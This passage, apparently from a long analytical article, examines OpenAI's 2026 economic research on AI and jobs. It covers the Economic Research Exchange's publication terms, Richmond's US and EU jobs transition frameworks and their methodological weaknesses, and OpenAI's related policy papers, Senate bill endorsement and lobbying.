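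In October he drew on the paper at a conference in Washington. Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025) quoted him as saying that AI was "more of an accelerant to what you're doing, rather than a substitute". He thought the paper could be useful to elected officials. He limited the claim to most people using the platform and acknowledged that jobs would change. But an official who read only the headline could easily have mistaken a finding about consumer chats for one about the whole labour market.

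Even for consumer use, the data cannot show whether ChatGPT replaces workers. Deming said he had asked it for a long report on assisted living options for his parents, and that he would probably have paid several thousand dollars for one. He gave this as an example of consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. But if he would otherwise have hired a consultant, ChatGPT also replaced the consultant's work, and in the usage data this would look like a satisfied user getting advice.

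Route Fifty contrasted Chatterji's remarks with those of Dario Amodei, the head of the rival AI company Anthropic, who had said in September that people "deserve to know" about possible large job losses. Anthropic has interests too, so its warnings also need checking. eWeek noted that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation.

### The Economic Research Exchange

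One remedy is to let outsiders use the data. In June 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, a programme for external economists that it hoped would produce "credible, independent evidence" on AI's effects (OpenAI, 2026). In the request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor, which comes to $70,000 for a six-month project.

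OpenAI chooses the projects. It judges them on methods, feasibility and relevance to the Economic Research team's priorities, and it did not mention an outside panel. The suggested topics are still broad, and honest answers to some of them could embarrass OpenAI. They include which occupations are losing work to AI, who is not benefiting from it, and whether it makes markets more concentrated or businesses more dependent on platforms.

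OpenAI named the first group in August, with 14 individuals or teams and 19 researchers in total. They include Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley. The public list makes it harder to suppress a study, because other economists can ask what happened if it never appears. This check is imperfect because many projects fail for ordinary reasons.

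The researchers get approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, and they or their assistants must analyze it themselves. This gives them more independence than if OpenAI's staff did the analysis. OpenAI still decides which data to approve, and it ruled out sharing conversations "under any circumstances". That rule protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how OpenAI's software classified the messages. "How People Use ChatGPT" offers its code on request, which helps others understand the method but not repeat it on the same data.

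OpenAI promised researchers independence in study design and analysis, but not in publication. They must share intermediate findings with the team and coordinate any publication through an "OpenAI review path", which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly normal concerns for a company sharing sensitive data, but "appropriate context" is much vaguer and could mean anything from adding a missing caveat to softening an unwelcome result.

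OpenAI did not claim a right to veto papers, but it also did not set a deadline for its review or say that researchers could publish over its objections. Each project must produce at least one piece of writing, which can be a memo, so a researcher could meet the requirement without publishing anything.

OpenAI described these terms as preliminary, and the contracts the researchers signed may be better or worse. The shortest projects were to last two to six months, so the first results were due between about October 2026 and early 2027. A fixed deadline for OpenAI's review would make the programme more independent, and so would a right for researchers to publish despite any objection that did not concern privacy or the law.

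## Jobs research, legislation and lobbying in 2026

In April 2026, four months after WIRED reported claims that OpenAI was reluctant to publish bad news about jobs, the Economic Research team released its main study of the subject, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond 2026). Alex Martin Richmond sorted 921 occupations, which cover 99.7% of US employment, by what AI is likely to do to them over the next few years. Richmond put 18% of jobs at relatively high short-term risk of automation but said this was not a forecast of job losses.

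The method starts from the exposure scores in "GPTs are GPTs", the 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers, and adds two more questions:

1. Can AI do a large share of the job's tasks? If not, Richmond expects less immediate change.
2. If AI makes the work cheaper, will customers buy enough extra to keep the same number of people busy? If so, the job may grow.
3. If demand will not keep up, does the work still need a person? If so, the job will probably reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers. If not, it is at higher risk of automation.

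The table gives Richmond's results for the four groups. The usage column shows the estimated share of each job's task time spent on tasks that people already ask ChatGPT to do.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Task time AI could affect | Task time reflected in ChatGPT use | Rise in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 0.3 points |
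| Likely to reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 0.3 points |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 0.6 points |

The job totals do not match. Richmond gave 153.7 million in the text and 147.9 million in a flowchart. OpenAI gave about 148 million in its Global Affairs summary but labelled the chart below it 152 million. This barely affects the results, since 18% is about 27 million jobs either way.

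Richmond also thought employment could fall in the group likely to reorganise. That group and the jobs at higher risk of automation together make up 42% of American jobs. This is some evidence against the claim that the team avoided the subject, although the report came out after the claim became public.

### A lawyer's job in the Framework

AI can draft contracts and summarise evidence, so lawyers score highly on exposure. Richmond's dividing line was about 15 hours of AI-suitable tasks in a 40-hour week.

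For the second question, Richmond gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model a description of each occupation and its tasks. The model estimated how much more of the occupation's output customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand.

Suppose AI lets law firms do the same work with 10% fewer hours, and they cut their prices by 10%. If clients then buy 5% more legal work, an elasticity of 0.5, the firms need about 5.5% fewer lawyers, because 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. If clients buy 15% more, the firms need 3.5% more lawyers. The number of lawyers needed stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.1. These numbers are illustrative, because Richmond did not give a figure for lawyers in the text.

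GPT-5.4 also classified each job by whether it needs a person. The reason could be regulatory, such as a licence or legal responsibility; relational, such as trust or care; or physical. Lawyers are in the regulatory category, so OpenAI's summary gives them as an example of a job that will reorganise, because people will still need lawyers but each lawyer may handle more cases.

All three steps rest on judgement. The exposure scores come from ratings that people and GPT-4 made in 2023, and a language model supplied the other two answers. Richmond called the elasticities "GPT-generated proxies" and warned that they were no substitute for good causal evidence. The main text attributes them to GPT-5.4, but the appendix to GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. Richmond found the estimates "largely consistent" with published research, but the model's figures for teachers, 0.3 to 0.45, are roughly half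 the 0.72 that economists measured in Wisconsin.

The classification of lawyers depends heavily on the estimate of demand. Many people who need a lawyer cannot afford one, so cheaper legal work could attract many new clients. OpenAI used this argument to put tutors and financial advisers in the growth group, and a higher estimate of demand elasticity would put lawyers there too.

OpenAI's own account of the groups is inconsistent. Richmond listed software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*, which quotes Chatterji, put them in the growth group. OpenAI's summary instead gave them as an example of a job that will reorganise. It also put teachers in that group, while Axios had them facing less immediate change. A list of all 921 results would settle the matter, but Richmond did not publish one, promising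 instead a technical appendix with more detail.

Asking an OpenAI model which workers OpenAI's products could replace also creates a conflict of interest. This conflict does not show that the answers are biased. If OpenAI published its prompts, outside economists could test for bias by putting the same questions to other companies' models.

### The check against ChatGPT data

Richmond checked the groups against work-related messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts in the second half of 2025. The data did not include users' occupations, so Richmond matched the messages to the task lists in the O*NET database. A café owner who asks ChatGPT to check the café's books therefore adds to the figure for bookkeepers.

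Axios said the result showed how much bookkeepers and data-entry workers themselves use AI, but the data cannot show this. A café owner, for example, may be using ChatGPT instead of hiring a bookkeeper.

Richmond reported that people use ChatGPT about three times as much for the jobs at highest risk as for jobs under less immediate pressure. The table's figures give a ratio of 3.7. OpenAI's summary instead described use as three times as common in the riskiest jobs as in the whole workforce. The workforce average is about 13.5% by Richmond's figures, so the correct ratio is about 1.8.

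The usage data support only part of the Framework, though Richmond thought they validated it. People use ChatGPT almost as much for the jobs that may grow as for those at highest risk. Usage therefore helps to separate exposed jobs from the rest, but is little help in predicting which exposed jobs will shrink. In all four groups, current use covers 22% to 31% of what AI could do, and the share is highest in the growth group.

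The unemployment rate rose most in the least exposed jobs, which seems reassuring. But Richmond classified unemployed people by their last job, so the figures leave out anyone still looking for a first one. OpenAI acknowledged that the effects might appear first in hiring, entry-level work or wages.

Richmond also warned that AI could eventually make some work so cheap and abundant that demand would not keep up, even in occupations where demand responds strongly to price. This resembles the long-run collapse in wages that Tom Cunningham had wanted economists to study, but the Framework covers only the near term.

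### Brussels and Sintra

Two months later the team adapted the Framework for Europe. In *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, Richmond (2026) used the EU's own list of 2,609 occupations and new estimates of demand and the need for people. Richmond estimated that 14% of employment has higher automation potential, 27% is likely to reorganise, 12% may grow and 47% will see less immediate change.

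Richmond said Europe's automation figure was lower because relatively more people there work in manufacturing, skilled trades, care and public services. A change in method may also have contributed. In the American report, Richmond defined the automation group to include jobs that do not need a person and for which the effect of demand was "ambiguous". In the European report, Richmond moved such jobs to the reorganisation group if the estimated fall in employment was no more than 0.5%. If this rule was new, it would have lowered the automation share and raised the reorganisation share, which is the difference Richmond reported.

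Among individual countries, Germany and Greece had the largest share of jobs with higher automation potential, at 17%, followed by Italy at 16%. Luxembourg had the largest share that may grow, at 22%. Richmond lacked detailed employment data for most countries, and so assumed the same mix of jobs within each broad occupational group everywhere. In a test with Finnish data, no group's share changed by more than 0.85 percentage points, which suggests that the assumption matters little for Finland.

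The assumption limits what the comparison can show. Richmond argued that licensing, collective bargaining and public budgets shape how AI affects jobs, but the country figures do not capture national differences in any of these. Richmond also did not check the figures against ChatGPT use in Europe.

The report's policy advice includes:

- national readiness plans that link AI adoption to training, employment services and income support
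- a larger role for the AI Observatory, an EU monitoring project, in tracking vacancies, wages and job moves
- basic AI literacy for all workers
- trials to find out which kinds of support raise earnings

Most of this would be sensible whether the automation share were 10% or 25%. The percentages give governments a reason to prepare, but little guidance on which programmes would work or how much to spend. AI literacy would also help OpenAI, because more people would be able to use its products.

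Chatterji wrote in the foreword that the team was launching the report for his visit to Brussels and a European Central Bank (ECB) summit, where he would meet policymakers. Global Affairs published the summary, OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026). Richmond's report also included a promise to develop its ideas into "concrete policy recommendations" over the following months. The economists were therefore openly helping to shape policy as well as supplying evidence.

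At the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, Chatterji spoke with Philip Lane, the bank's chief economist, before an audience of central bankers. Chatterji argued that a task's exposure to AI does not mean AI will replace the worker, according to 杨's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI cause unemployment?"). He gave the example of his father, an economist who got a personal computer in 1985. The computer freed his father from running regressions on a mainframe with punched cards and made him more productive.

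The story is a good example of a job that reorganises. But people who punched cards for a living had a different experience, and the Framework is mainly meant to tell such cases apart. Chatterji also said the expected drop in software jobs had not happened.

### The policy papers

OpenAI released its broadest economic proposals, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", in early April 2026, before the Framework. On the paper's web page, the company called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It offered grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for its models, for work that built on the proposals. It planned to hold discussions at the OpenAI Workshop in Washington, which it now expected to open in May. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses.

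The proposals came out before the Framework, so they could not cite the published version, but the research refers readers to the proposals. In his preface to the American report, Chatterji mentioned the industrial policy paper as one of the ways OpenAI was helping people prepare. Richmond advised readers to consider the Framework's policy ideas alongside that paper.

Salvaggio (2026) described OpenAI's paper as marketing presented as policy in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*. In one section of the paper, OpenAI asks policymakers to help workers start businesses with AI but gives government no specific role. Salvaggio considered this section a product pitch. In other sections, OpenAI calls for subsidised access to AI and public support for the energy projects AI companies need.

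Salvaggio also compared the paper with SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI had opposed. The bill provided for outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster, and OpenAI was now proposing similar measures. Salvaggio acknowledged that OpenAI might have objected to state regulation or to the bill's details rather than to its aims.

Some of the proposals, however, go well beyond what the company needs. OpenAI called for higher taxes on capital gains, which its own investors would pay, and for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of the gains from AI. It could have left both out if it wanted only cheap power and light regulation. Salvaggio objects that the fund would tie social programmes to the success of the AI industry. That is a drawback, but people without investments would still gain a stake that they do not have now.

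OpenAI risks little by suggesting a tax that Congress is unlikely to pass soon. Lobbying for the tax or supporting a particular bill would be better evidence of commitment.

OpenAI (2026) published a shorter public policy agenda on 3 June. In the section on work, OpenAI supports training, regional AI hubs and "workforce transparency measures", and says that it regularly publishes data on how people use its tools. It also mentions tax reform, public wealth funds and portable benefits, which workers keep when they change jobs. The section does not name the Framework or use its figures. In the introduction, OpenAI says that as many women as men use its tools. It gives no source, but "How People Use ChatGPT" includes a similar finding.

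The clearest policy use of the research is in OpenAI's April summary, where Global Affairs suggested policies for every group except the jobs with less immediate change. Its suggestions differed slightly from Richmond's. For jobs that may grow, Richmond suggested changes to public procurement and service reimbursement, among other things, while Global Affairs recommended "policies that encourage adoption", which would bring OpenAI more customers. But both versions also suggested staffing rules or standards for jobs that will reorganise, and these could limit how far employers replace people with AI.

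Just before the November midterms, Lehane told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that AI would be "*the* issue in 2028" and that voters in that year's presidential race would want a leader like Franklin Roosevelt or Lincoln to guide them through it. The next day, Stanciuc reported on the five AI tests Lehane had set for 2028.

His team had been collecting proposals since August on data centres, economic opportunity, international standards and "speed limits" for the most powerful systems. The economic ideas included support for displaced workers and easier ways to start a business. These ideas overlap with the economic research team's subject, but Lehane cited none of its research when he spoke to VandeHei and Allen.

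### The Senate bill

OpenAI supported one bill close to the team's work. U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* on 30 April, five days after OpenAI's summary of the Framework. Under the bill, AI developers and users could voluntarily give the Labor Department data on how people use AI at work, and the department would report on it. The Senate referred the bill to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions.

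Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, endorsed it the same day, saying in a statement published by Senator Warner's office (2026) that it would help ground policy "in evidence rather than speculation". Richmond had made a similar argument, urging governments to invest in better data on occupations, but there is no sign that the senators relied on the Framework.

The bill could correct a weakness in OpenAI's research, which is that outsiders have to take much of the data on trust. Comparable figures from several companies would let economists check whether a pattern in ChatGPT data also appears elsewhere. *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson among the bill's endorsers.

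The U.S. Senate's draft *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026) would also suit the companies, because they could choose whether to take part. In the draft, Warner and Budd promised to protect trade secrets and reduce "fragmentation across States". But a company could withhold data that contained bad news. Compulsory reporting would prevent that, though it would burden the companies more and perhaps hurt the bill's chances.

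### Lobbyists and economists

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose during 2026. The company reported spending $890,000 in the last quarter of 2025 in its *Lobbying Report* (2026). It spent about $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.2 million in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Both 2026 totals were records for OpenAI at the time, though Anthropic spent more in each quarter.

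The latest lobbying disclosures cover July to September. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, put combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter.

The filing for late 2025 lists four lobbyists: Park, Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald and Matt Rimkunas. Neither Chatterji nor Richmond is among them, and there is no record of any OpenAI economist registering since. The lobbyists' listed subjects were AI, computing infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. They contacted the Labor Department, among others, but the filing does not record whether they discussed jobs.

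OpenAI was also expanding its lobbying staff. In April, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that the company had hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. In September, Curi's *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported three more hires to work on state policy. One was Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff of the Council of Economic Advisers, where Chatterji had also worked. OpenAI hired her to run policy and partnerships in the Northeast, not to do research.

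Lehane calls the state strategy "reverse federalism". OpenAI encourages large states to pass similar AI laws, which together act as a national standard while Congress fails to agree on one. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, counted more than $300,000 in OpenAI lobbying spending in California for the 2025–2026 session and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025.

The absence of economists from the federal lobbying register is limited evidence that OpenAI's research and lobbying are separate. The Lobbying Disclosure Act generally requires people to register only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for the client on lobbying over three months. Chatterji could brief officials occasionally without meeting that threshold. The law does not count public speeches or published papers as lobbying contacts, nor does it cover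 his meetings in Brussels.

Research counts as lobbying activity if the researcher prepares it for use in a lobbying contact, so a private memo for a meeting with a senator could qualify. A public report normally would not, even if lobbyists later gave it to the same senator.
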